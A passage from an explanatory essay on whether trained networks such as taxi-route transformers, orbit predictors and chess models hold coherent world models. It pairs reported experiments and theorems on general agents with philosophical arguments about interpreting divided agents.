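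They compared this *next-latent* training with ordinary training on random walks and with training the network to predict several turns ahead. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, tried similar changes on the shortest-path routes. Their enhanced version trains the network to predict several turns ahead and pulls each long-range prediction towards the internal state the network reaches when it follows the true route.

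| Routes | What the network learns to predict | Compression | Valid routes with random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | Next turn | 0.65 | 85% |
| Random walks | Several turns | 0.64 | 95% |
| Random walks | Several turns, jointly | 0.32 | 87% |
| Random walks | Next turn and next internal state | 0.71 | 95% |
| Shortest paths | Next turn | 0.108 | 69% |
| Shortest paths | Eight turns | 0.114 | 72% |
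| Shortest paths | Eight turns and later internal states | 0.143 | 73% |

The detour figures can be compared only within each type of route. Teoh and colleagues forced 75% of the moves, and Zhong and colleagues forced 1%.

Next-latent training gives the best scores on random walks, and the map that Teoh and colleagues drew from the network's routes has only scattered false streets, most of them short. The network's internal states are also more compact, occupying about 53 effective dimensions compared with 160 after ordinary training. Beckmann and colleagues' probes of the same network identified the next intersection 94.8% of the time, compared with 81.9% after ordinary training, as one would hope from practice at predicting the next state. However, the gain in compression is modest, and it is even smaller in Beckmann and colleagues' measurements (0.556 against 0.523).

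These results also weaken the link that the original study found between compression and coping with detours. Predicting several turns ahead raised the share of completed routes by ten points but did not change compression. Joint prediction halved compression without making the network worse at detours. Once a network navigates fairly well, its compression score is a poor guide to how it will cope when it has to leave its route.

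Training a network to predict further ahead can also teach it steps that don't exist. Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a miniature world that has two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. A network that learns only the next step learns that A leads to C. If it also learns to predict two steps ahead, it learns that A is later followed by E. Because D leads to E too, the training strengthens a step from A to D, which never occurs. In a made-up street network with 100 intersections, the average probability of this kind of illegal shortcut rose sixfold when the network predicted four steps rather than one, though only to about one in 7,500. Tying the predictions to later internal states removed roughly half of the increase.

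On Manhattan's shortest routes, the combined method raised the accuracy of a location probe from 92.6% to 96.7%. But compression stayed below 0.15, and precision on the distinction test fell from 0.36 to 0.29. The better training target helped a little, but neither version made up for the lack of routes that turn back or wander.

### A poor map, or a good map badly used

For the two networks trained on shortest routes, the view from inside supports MIT's blunt verdict on their maps. For the random-walk network, that verdict was a reasonable guess from the routes, and it now looks wrong. All three networks fail the compression test, two of them because they never learned much of the map and the third mostly because it doesn't use its map reliably. (On the last point, the partial success of the repair leaves room for other causes.)

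Vafa and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, but their paper suggests a possible one. The random-walk network still falls short of recovering the map by their definition, which concerns only outputs. They also hoped that such tests would help scientists who train a network on data to learn something new about the world. Beckmann and colleagues found the network's map by averaging its activity at each real intersection, which required having the true map first. A scientist without the true map would still have only the network's routes to study.

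Li and colleagues set out criteria for a network that both learns a world model and uses it, and the edited positions are evidence of use. But an agent can use a model in some situations and not in others, as Egan's friend did in the power cut. The taxi network also has the information, but in a particular kind of situation that information doesn't guide its next step.

The taxi network seems to have a single picture of Manhattan, unlike Lewis, who was divided between two pictures of a town. An observer could have suspected this without looking inside the network, by sorting the rides in advance by how far the taxi had come and how far it had to go. The short rides would have agreed almost perfectly with Manhattan, and the long ones would have fit the same map with more and more mistakes.

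## How far success at many tasks points to one model

The taxi networks had only one task, continuing a route. The resident's answers were better evidence of a map when the questions were more varied. A wide enough range of tasks might therefore force an agent to have a single model of the world. Some researchers have tested this idea by giving trained networks new tasks, and others have proved theorems about it.

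### From orbits to forces

The astronomer Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also explains tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has learned anything like Newton's law.

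A transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a list of positions at regular intervals, predicted the orbits in new systems almost perfectly. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 1/6,000 of the error from predicting that every planet stays where it is.

The researchers then retrained the network to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. A network that already used something equivalent to this law should need only a few examples. Given the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, the retrained network predicted the rest poorly. A simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities did well by averaging the forces at the two most similar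 points.

Next, they retrained the network on thousands of other solar systems and had a program search for a formula that matched the strengths of the forces the network predicted. They ran the search on five random samples of 1,000 predictions and got a different formula each time.

| Sample | Formula for the network's forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
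| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these leave out distance altogether. When the program searched the predictions of the simple method, it found Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five formulas are good evidence that the network's forces follow no simple law, but weak evidence of fragmentation. All five samples came from the same retrained network, which computes one fixed function from orbits to forces. The samples were also random, so an observer could not use a condition, like being on the train, to predict which formula would appear. If no short formula fits the network's predictions well, a search program will fit the quirks of whichever sample it gets.

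The researchers largely answered the possible objection that the task was unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but when a star is much heavier than its planets, a planet's path hardly depends on that mass, so nobody could work it out from the positions. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which makes the planet's mass irrelevant. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths do reveal the masses. The search then still returned a wrong formula, m₁/eʳ.

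### What a network carries over to new tasks

Force is only one quantity, and Vafa and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on choosing the right one. They used *inductive bias*, a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when its examples fit many. For example, a learner that represents a town as a set of places will treat whatever is true of a place as true whatever route led there.

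One of their worlds is a line of five squares, and a history is a list of steps left, steps right and pauses. The researchers labelled each square 0 or 1 at random, retrained a network on 100 histories, each paired with the label of the square where it ended, and looked at the labels the network gave to other histories. They did this 100 times, with new random labels each time. A network that keeps track of the squares should always give the same label to histories that end on the same square, and should often give different labels to histories that end on different squares. These checks apply the ideas behind sequence compression and sequence distinction to what a network learns next instead of what it already does.

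On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same square consistently and 0.68 for telling squares apart, even though the next step it rated most likely was always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer with no training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training improved neither score.

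But random labels are an unusual thing to learn, and the same Othello network did much better on more natural tasks. When retrained to predict which colour had more tiles on the board, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the network that had not been trained on games. Training on games had evidently taught it something useful about boards, though perhaps something coarser than the full position, since it was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. One would expect this from a network trained only to predict the next move.

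### Chess games chosen to cause mistakes

A network can also appear to have learned the rules of a game because it is given only familiar positions. Balogh and Jelasity trained their 24 chess networks on six collections of games, using four training methods for each. Three collections contained random legal moves. The other three contained high-quality games, games played by the chess program Stockfish, and games people played online.

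In the most effective attack tested, the opponent plays whichever legal move makes the network give the highest probability to some illegal reply. Each network played from 1,000 openings taken from its own training games. The table shows the results for networks that were trained in the ordinary way, to predict what comes next, and that chose among their four most likely continuations at each point.

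| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary unseen games | Attacked games with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| 2 million random | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 95.8% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.4% | 99.8% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 99.8% | 78.7% |
| 16 million online | 99.9% | 65.4% |

The last column makes the networks look worse at the rules than they are, because it also counts games in which the network wrongly declared the game over. When the network trained on 10 million random games always played its likeliest move, the attack caused an error in 97% of games, but the network played an illegal move in only 44.5%. That is still far more than the roughly 4% expected if illegal moves came at random at the rate seen in ordinary play. The network's ordinary rate was about one illegal move in 700, and the games under attack lasted about 26 replies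 on average.

The network trained on online games looked the most reliable. When it always played the move it rated most likely, the attack succeeded in a little under 40% of games. But when Balogh and Jelasity began games with 60 random legal moves instead of a familiar opening, the attack succeeded in 86%. Much of the network's apparent grasp of the rules depended on being in positions that people tend to reach.

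### What competence at many goals forces

These networks did well within a task or range of positions but badly outside it. Mathematicians have asked what follows if an agent does well at nearly everything. A theorem from 1970 is summed up by the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the theorem proves much less than this, since a controller that takes the same action in every state can satisfy it. They prove a stronger result under the following assumptions.

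- The world has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other. The chances of moving between states never change. The agent always sees which state it is in, and has at least two actions.
- A goal is a sequence of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of things in the longest sequence.
- The agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. For every goal up to a certain depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its maximum failure rate.

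Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean an estimate of how likely each action, taken in each state, is to lead to each of the other states. They show how to work out such a model from the agent's choices alone.

Suppose a robot moves between a hall and a store through a swing door that sometimes jams. It can push or wait. Pushing from the hall takes it into the store with probability p and otherwise leaves it in the hall. Pushing from the store always brings it back.

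To find out what the robot has learned about p, an observer gives it a goal it can meet in either of two ways. If it starts by waiting, at most k of its next ten pushes from the hall must succeed. If it starts by pushing, more than k of the next ten must succeed. The opening action only commits the robot to one option and doesn't count towards the ten. If p is 0.7, the chances are as follows.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better opening |
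|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Push |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Push |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Wait |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Wait |

A perfect robot switches from pushing to waiting at k = 7, and the observer divides 7 by the ten pushes to get an estimate of 0.7. The value of k at the switch is always within one of the average number of successes, so goals with more pushes give a more accurate estimate.

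The method also works on a mediocre robot. If δ is 0.5, the robot has to choose an option that is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. At k = 5 it must still open with a push, and at k = 8 it must wait. It can therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the observer will estimate p at between 0.6 and 0.8. For N pushes, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) ).

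With a thousand pushes, even this mediocre robot would give p away to within about 0.02.

Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome gives the whole model. The taxi map, with 4,580 intersections and eight directions, would have about 168 million combinations. If there is even one required goal that the agent has no chance of achieving, δ is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

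In practice the method can work even when agents fail completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. All the agents had such failures, yet the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from about 0.16 for the least experienced agents to 0.03 for the most experienced. But these agents were built to learn a model from experience and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the method can find a model that is known to be there. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would develop one.

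### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

If the robot only ever has to achieve goals with its next action, the observer learns nothing about p. A robot in the hall that is told to be in the store one step from now will push the door whether the door works nine times in ten or once in a hundred. It only needs to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to succeed.

Richens and colleagues prove in general that no set of one-step choices, even perfect ones, can rule out any value of any of the probabilities. This is because in a world where every action has the same effect, all choices are equally good whatever the probabilities are. Longer goals can rule out some values because they can make the agent choose between a success that depends on the door working often and one that depends on it working rarely.

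The theorem is also compatible with the results on orbits. Richens and colleagues define a good world model as one that predicts well what comes next, and the orbit network predicted the next positions extremely well. The network lacked a description of the planets in terms of masses and forces, but the theorem doesn't imply that it would have one.

### Agents that adapt to changes in the world

An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), considers an agent with one goal in a world that changes. It proves that if the agent can adapt to a large enough set of changes, it must have learned a causal model, which specifies which things affect which others as well as how often they occur together.

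Suppose a shopkeeper orders either umbrellas or sun hats for tomorrow. She earns 1 if she orders umbrellas and it rains, or hats and it doesn't, and nothing otherwise. Someone tells her that a machine will make it rain with probability q, and that otherwise the weather will be left alone. If r is the usual chance of rain, the total chance is q + (1 − q)r, and she should switch to umbrellas when this passes one half. If she switches at q = 0.375, then r must be 0.2. As in the robot example, we can work out a probability from the point where her choice changes.

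A causal model matters because different changes call for different responses. If somebody has set a shop's barometer to "wet" by hand, the shopkeeper should ignore it. If she knew only that "wet" readings and rain go together, she would order umbrellas.

Richens and Everitt describe a procedure that uses such switching points to recover the full network of causes that affect how well the agent does. It works in almost all worlds of the kind they consider, and the exceptions require finely balanced probabilities. If the agent is slightly worse than perfect, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to its shortfall, and the procedure may miss weak causes.

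The proof sets demanding conditions, since the agent must do well under every change that alters a variable without reference to the others, and under every random mixture of such changes. The agent is told what has changed, and its best decision must depend on the state of the world. The proof also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the world in ways that matter to the outcome. This assumption holds for a shopkeeper guessing the weather but not for a robot pushing a door. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up paper that extends the result to decisions that do affect the world.

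### Chance, hidden states and average performance

The theorem about goals assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, provided their failure rate is below one half. The limit is there because a robot can keep its failure rate on these goals to one half or less without knowing anything about p. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide whether to open by pushing or waiting, then carries out its choice as well as it can. It succeeds half the time, whatever k is, so it is always at least half as good as the best robot.

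Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state of the world, and shows that competence at a much smaller family of goals is enough.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good *average* performance instead of some success at every goal, which is much closer to what anyone can measure. This weakens the conclusion, which limits only the average error across all the probabilities in the model. Longer goals reduce part of that error, but not the part that depends on the agent's average shortfall. An agent could therefore satisfy the condition and still be badly wrong about a small part of its world.

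Nayebi also proves a result for agents that see only part of their environment. If two histories call for different predictions, and the agent's tasks depend on the difference, then an agent that does well must remember enough to tell them apart. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent keeps track of differences its tasks never test.

### What a divided agent could still do

These theorems limit how much competent fragments can disagree. Suppose one body of beliefs guides the robot on the day shift and another guides it at night, and both meet the conditions of the theorem. Then each one's estimate of p is close to the truth, so the two estimates are close to each other. If each is within 0.02 of the true value, they differ by at most 0.04.

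A robot with seriously conflicting beliefs would fail some of the goals. Suppose p is 0.7, but in its night fragment the robot believes it is 0.2. Asked to choose between at most two successes in ten and more than two, the robot at night chooses at most two by waiting first. That gives it about a 0.2% chance of success, when the other choice would have given it 99.8%. Lewis could keep two incompatible pictures of Princeton because his walks tested so little of either. A few trips to unfamiliar addresses on both sides of the railway would probably have shown him that something was wrong.

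The theorems establish that an agent competent at enough goals can't have models that differ much, at least on matters that affect those goals. They don't apply to many of the divided agents in the philosophical literature, because those agents aren't competent in this way.

The theorems also cover only behaviour that the goals test. If Ron plays chess well enough, an observer might work out a rich model from his moves but would learn nothing about the fragment that guides his advice, because giving advice is not one of the goals. The observer would have to test both chess and advice, and Ron would fail half of the tests. A wide range of tasks can even encourage division. Nayebi proves that when tasks come in separate blocks, good performance favours an agent whose information is divided into matching modules.

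Richens and colleagues describe a version of their theorem for agents with false beliefs. It assumes that the agent's choices are nearly the best ones according to the agent's own model, rather than nearly the best in the real world. The same procedure then recovers that model. This would help interpret a resident who is consistently wrong about her town. But it assumes that one model guides all of her choices, so it can't be used to argue that she has only one.

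Even when the theorem applies and an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, the agent need not store or use that model as one thing. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent plans with it. A robot could pass the test with ten pushes by memorising eleven answers, one for each value of k from 0 to 10. The observer would still recover 0.7, though the robot would hold no estimate of p. It could also keep the answers for small k in one store and those for large k in another.

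Memorising answers becomes harder as the number of goals grows, so success at many tasks is still good evidence that an agent has something like a map. Poor performance is weaker evidence that it lacks one. The random-walk taxi network, for example, had learned a better map than its choices on long rides suggested.

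## Is there one world model for behaviour to reveal?

The claim that the random-walk taxi network had a better map than its choices suggested assumes that it had a definite map. A sceptic can doubt this about any agent whose behaviour fits no single coherent model of the world.

1. "The agent's world model" is a proper target for inference only if something answers to the phrase and the evidence could single it out.
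2. If an agent is divided, no unified model fits all its behaviour, so no unified model answers to the phrase.
3. A theorist can allow looser kinds of model until something fits. But then a great many models fit, and they disagree with each other, so the evidence can't single one out.
4. So for a divided agent, "the agent's world model" names nothing definite.

Philosophers have had similar doubts about ordinary people since W. V. Quine's work on translation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, his doctrine of indeterminacy implies that there is never a single correct way to work out what other people mean and believe. If too many models fit the divided agents in the sceptic's argument, too many may fit everyone else as well.

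### A north that turns

A theorist can always fit a unified model to a divided agent by making facts about the world depend on the agent's context. Suppose we describe Lewis with a single set of worlds in which north depends on where he is. While he is on Nassau Street, north lies at right angles to the street. When he boards the train, north turns 90 degrees to lie along the tracks. The street and the railway are parallel throughout. These worlds are odd but consistent, and someone who believed he lived in one of them would point exactly where Lewis points.

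The same trick works for taxis if the streets can depend on everything the taxi has done so far. A world with a separate state for every possible list of turns fits any network's output perfectly. With eight directions there are about 10^45 lists of 50 turns, compared with 21 million states for the real Manhattan. Such a world also fits whatever the network does next, so we can't use it to predict one ride from another. Egan thinks some pattern of behaviour should be able to rule out a given interpretation of a subject, but no pattern could rule out this one.

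Crediting Lewis with a belief in the turning north does yield predictions, but they are probably wrong. If a friend on Nassau Street asked him which way north would be from the train, a believer in the turning north would say "along the tracks". Lewis would presumably say "across them", because on the street he thinks that the tracks run east–west. Once on board, he would contradict himself. The believer would also expect a compass needle to swing as he stepped onto the train. And Lewis gave up both of his old pictures when he put his beliefs together, whereas a believer in the turning north would have had no conflict to resolve.

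A theorist could patch the model by adding that north changes direction except when a friend asks about it in advance. Each patch restores the fit but makes the model predict less about new cases, and after enough patches it is only a list of what Lewis does. Norby made this complaint about fragments, and it applies equally to world models. So the sceptic should say that no unified model *worth having* fits a divided agent. That requires a standard other than fit for choosing between models, but the sceptic's claim that too many models fit depends on there being no such standard.

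### Two traders who make the same bets

The trouble with fit also affects agents who aren't divided. Suppose a market trader thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not. Money is worth twice as much to her if it rains, because customers will stay at home and she will be short of it. A second trader has a credence of 2/3 in rain and values money equally in both kinds of weather. A bookmaker offers each of them a small bet that wins £a if it rains and loses £b if it doesn't. The expected utilities are:

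- first trader: ½ × 2a − ½ × b = a − b/2
- second trader: ⅔ × a − ⅓ × b = ⅔(a − b/2)

Both are positive exactly when a is more than half of b, so we can't distinguish the two traders by offering them bets of this kind. For example, both will take a bet that wins £10 or loses £15 and refuse one that wins £10 or loses £25.

Paying the traders for accurate forecasts doesn't help tell their beliefs apart. Suppose the bookmaker asks each trader for a probability of rain and fines her in proportion to the square of her error, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Both traders do best by saying 2/3. The second believes that number, but the first believes 1/2 and says 2/3 because a fine hurts her twice as much if it rains.

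A theorist can do the same with any credence. For example, they can attribute to someone a higher credence in rain, as long as they reduce the value the person places on everything that happens in the rain to match. If they do this for everything the person cares about, not just money, no choice will reveal the difference.

Savage's theorem seems to rule this out by finding a single credence function, but that result depends on assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world. Meacham and Weisberg note that real people arguably don't value outcomes this way, and that if they don't, the standard theorems can't represent them correctly. Savage's method would give both traders a credence of 2/3, which is wrong for the first. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise objects that such theorems don't show that the probabilities they construct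 must be the person's degrees of belief.

The philosopher Lyle Zynda gave another example in 2000. He replaced each of a person's credences p with 9p + 1, so that the numbers run from 1 to 10. The second trader now has 7 for rain and 4 for no rain, which add up to 11. These numbers break the laws of probability, yet if she weighs each outcome by its number minus one, she makes the same choices as before. This is less worrying than it looks, because we can translate any claim about her old credences into one about the new numbers, which resembles switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The two traders, by contrast, really do disagree, because only one of them thinks rain is more likely than not.

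Credences can also vary without changing how much the person values rain or anything else they can observe. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, sets out Lewis's argument about possibilities that differ only in ways that never affect a person's evidence or behaviour. The table describes someone's attitudes to three such possibilities in two ways.

| Possibility | Credence (first) | Value (first) | Credence (second) | Value (second) |
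|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| B | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| C | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

In both descriptions the three credences add up to 0.6, and the average value, weighted by credence, is 7. The person will therefore make the same choices under either description, both now and after anything they could learn. Yet the first description makes C the most likely of the three, and the second rules it out. Elliott's example matters most for beliefs about remote things. Redescribing Lewis's credences in this way can't directly change which way he thinks Nassau Street runs, because that belief affects where he expects to end up.

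But in Lewis's case too, an observer can attribute different beliefs to him and still explain his behaviour by attributing different desires as well. Suppose Lewis knows that the street and the tracks both run northeast–southwest, but likes to point 45 degrees to the left of north when he is on the street and 45 degrees to the right of north when he is on the train. He would point in the same directions as before, but with a single accurate map of Princeton.

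Meacham and Weisberg's complaint about some defences of expected utility applies here. Many people would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 bag of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. A theorist could still describe them as maximizing utility by crediting them with a special preference for saving money on groceries. But then their utilities are just whatever their beliefs don't explain about their preferences, and it is trivial to say that they maximize utility.

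### Why simplicity may not be enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest description that fits a person's behaviour won't work in general, even though it would presumably avoid giving Lewis a peculiar preference about pointing. They describe what a person would do in every situation as the result of a reward function, which represents the person's goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into actions and includes all the person's biases and limitations.

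Even an observer who knows everything the person would do can't recover the two parts from that alone, because at least three implausible pairs always fit the same behaviour.

- The person has no goals, and the planner simply does what the person does.
- The person's only goal at each moment is to do what they in fact do, and the planner takes whichever action gives the most immediate reward.
- The person's only goal is to avoid doing what they do, and the planner always takes the worst action.

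A few extra lines of code would turn any description of the person's behaviour into one of these pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program, and show that the silly pairs are almost as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour. They also show that reversing both parts of a sensible pair hardly changes its length. For example, a chess player who wants to win and plays well can be redescribed, in a program of about the same length, as one who wants to lose and is extremely bad at losing.

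Armstrong and Mindermann separate goals from planning, not beliefs from desires, and they assume the observer has a correct description of the surroundings. But a person's false beliefs count as part of the planning, so an observer who can't separate goals from planning can't be sure of the beliefs either. Similarly, a blank map and a navigator with every route built in would fit the taxi network's output just as well as a good map and a navigator who sometimes gets lost.

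Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the silly pairs are simple, but they only conjecture that sensible pairs are much more complicated. Their case rests partly on how intricate human biases are. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to account for such details, but so would any program that reproduces the behaviour. If people really do have goals and plan how to reach them, the shortest such program might work the same way. The silly pairs would then be slightly longer, since a programmer would have to build them from that program. The sensible pair would be simpler by only a small margin, and a different programming language could reverse the order.

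Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs some assumptions about what people want and how they reason, which observation alone can't supply. They say people must already share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

Physics has much the same problem. A "law" that just lists everything that ever happens would fit the history of the universe perfectly, yet few people conclude that "the laws of nature" refers to nothing. So the sceptic asks too much in requiring the evidence *by itself* to single out a world model. It would be fairer to let observers add standards they have good reason to use anyway. The target can also be definite while leaving some details open, just as a flat map is no worse for leaving open where on the sheet to put the depot.

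One could also stipulate that an agent's world model is whatever map a chosen procedure produces. Meacham and Weisberg consider this move for credences, but object that someone who defines a term this way still has to show that it applies to what people were originally asking about. Vafa and colleagues' procedure draws a map from almost any set of routes, so drawing a map with flyovers from a taxi network's routes isn't enough to show that the network navigates by it.

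### What Karl ought to believe

Lewis proposed standards of this kind in *Radical interpretation* (1974), eight years before he wrote about Nassau Street. He imagined an observer who has to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means. The observer knows far more than Karl's behaviour. He knows every physical fact about Karl, including his history, the particles he is made of, and what causes what inside him. He looks for beliefs and desires that would make sense of Karl's actions and would be reasonable for someone who had lived Karl's life. Lewis called the requirement of reasonableness a principle of charity.

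We can use charity to distinguish the two traders. If both heard the same forecast of a 50% chance of rain and had no other information, the reasonable credence for each is 1/2. We would then conclude that the second trader also cares more about money when it rains, unless there is some sign that she misheard or distrusted the forecast.

In the Princeton case, charity rules out the reading on which Lewis believed that north turned, because nothing in his life could have suggested that boarding a train moves the North Pole. It also rules out the reading on which he liked pointing 45 degrees off. But it counts somewhat against the fragmented reading too, since a reasonable person would have noticed that his two pictures conflict. The best answer seems to be that each picture is reasonable on its own and that he rarely had occasion to compare them. If he had packed a compass to watch the needle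 swing, that would count against the fragmented reading. It would be a more serious problem if two readings did equally well by every standard but disagreed about which way he thought the street ran. Elliott explains that, on Lewis's approach, it would usually be indeterminate which of them was true.

Charity has a mixed record with the taxi networks. A network trained on tens of millions of random walks should know Manhattan's streets, and it largely does. But the network trained on noisy shortest paths also saw tens of millions of routes and learned little of the map, so an observer who judged only by the amount of evidence would have credited it with too much. People have a good sense of what a person is likely to learn from walking around a town, but much less sense of what a network is likely to learn from a list of turns.

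In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis wrote that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic way". On his later view, which belief an inner state counts as depends on what that state typically does in creatures of the same kind. If Lewis's inner state on the train typically makes people point along the tracks to show where north is, it counts as a belief that the tracks run north–south, even if it had some odd effect in him. This view is hard to apply to a taxi network, because nobody has settled which other networks are of its kind.

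### Patterns that pay for themselves

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a different standard in his 1991 paper *Real Patterns*. In his view, a pattern in data is real if someone could use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing them, even if they had to correct some errors separately. He thought of beliefs as patterns in behaviour that people use to predict each other.

The resident who has one map for walking and another for driving is an example. Suppose her 20 places lie on a grid of 16 by 16 street corners. Each place's position takes eight binary digits to record, so her two maps take 320 digits in all. A list of her 760 answers, at about ten digits each, takes 7,600. Even with a few more digits to record when she uses each map, the maps are far shorter than the list, so they are a real pattern.

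The second map is also worth including. Suppose five of the 20 places are in different positions on it than on the walking map. An observer who had only the walking map could get up to 170 of her 380 driving answers wrong. Correcting those one at a time would take about 3,200 digits, because each correction has to identify the question as well as the answer. The second map takes only 160 digits.

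Lewis's two pictures of Princeton would pass the same test if he gave directions often enough. With only three or four answers to explain, a list of them would be about as short as a description of the two pictures, so Dennett's standard would be inconclusive. If Lewis's answers varied from day to day in ways unrelated to where he was, that would be evidence against the two pictures.

A rough calculation also counts in favour of the random-walk taxi network. Recording Manhattan's 9,846 streets takes about 27 binary digits each, or 270,000 in all. Each turn in a ride takes three digits to record without a map, since there are eight directions, but only a little over one with a map, because intersections have about two exits on average. The map saves nearly two digits a turn, so it makes up for its own length after roughly 150,000 turns, or 1,500 rides of 100 turns each. It would take longer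 to beat a cleverer list, such as one that used shorter codes for common directions. The record would also have to include illegal turns, but fewer than one in ten rides in Beckmann and colleagues' rerun contained any. By Dennett's standard, then, the real Manhattan is a pattern in the network's routes, although the network failed the compression test.

The map with the flyovers could still be the better pattern. A researcher could test this by drawing that map from half of the network's routes and checking whether it describes the other half, including the illegal turns, more briefly than a real map of Manhattan plus a list of errors. If it did, this would count against the claim that the network has a good map and uses it badly.

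Dennett partly agrees with the sceptic. One observer might prefer a simple pattern with many errors, and another a complicated pattern with few. Both patterns can be real, and Dennett thought that when the observers disagree about a particular belief, there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right.

### Letting the inside decide

Li and colleagues would settle such disputes by looking inside the system. Their definition of a world model includes conditions meant to rule out trivial cases. One of their examples is a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Researchers found a single unit, or "neuron", in the network whose activity tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote unfavourable text when they held the unit at zero and favourable text when they held it at one.

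They say such a discovery should meet three conditions to be interesting. First, an equally simple function shouldn't be able to read the same fact directly from the network's input. Even counts of which words occur together contain a rough map of the world, so finding geography inside a language model doesn't show that the model learned it. Second, the fact shouldn't be readable from the output, as it would be if the network had been trained to report how pleased reviewers were. Third, changing the internal activity should change what the network does.

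The random-walk network's record of the taxi's position seems to meet all three conditions. A running total of the turns would give the right neighbourhood but probably not the right corner. The probabilities for the next turn don't identify the corner either, since many corners have the same exits. When Beckmann and colleagues edited the recorded position, the taxi's next turn changed to match.

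Nobody has studied how Lewis's brain stored his beliefs about Princeton, and what such a study found might not match his behaviour. A neuroscientist might find all three beliefs in a single store, with the street bringing one pair to mind and the train another. Lewis would then have one inconsistent body of beliefs by an internal standard, but an observer would still need two pictures to predict where he pointed. This finding would count against the theory that fragments are separate stores, but not against Elga and Rayo's access tables.

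This approach would also have a problem if two equally simple ways of reading a network found different maps in it, and editing either map changed the network's behaviour. In a milder case, Beckmann and colleagues read the taxi's position in the shortest-paths network much more accurately with a trained probe than by averaging. Li and colleagues leave researchers to decide which functions count as simple, so the sceptic can say that too many models fit the network's internals as well. But a researcher who can edit the network, unlike an observer who sees only its routes, can discard any map that can be edited without changing the network's turns.

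Li and colleagues don't expect to find a single complete model in every network. They define a *local* world model as one that affects what a network does only in some situations, and speculate that this may be the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems. They also think many networks may combine a world model with rough rules of thumb, as a network that plays Othello seems to do.

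### One true table, or a useful one

Elga and Rayo describe two attitudes a theorist can take to access tables. A realist holds that there is an objective fact about which table describes a person. The realist could try to identify that table by Lewis's method, with the added requirement that it explain as much of the person's rational behaviour as possible while staying systematic. A theorist who takes the "modelling" approach makes no claim about which table anyone really has, and judges tables by how useful they are.

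The two attitudes differ in unclear cases. Suppose Lewis is on the path between Nassau Street and the railway, and when asked which way is north, he sometimes points as he does on the street and sometimes as he does on the train. A realist would think there is a right answer about whether the path has its own row in his table, with credences divided between the two pictures, or he is switching at random between the two existing rows. Someone who took the modelling approach could choose whichever table was more convenient. Lewis's bets on the path might settle the matter, since a person with divided credences would accept long odds on either direction and refuse short ones.

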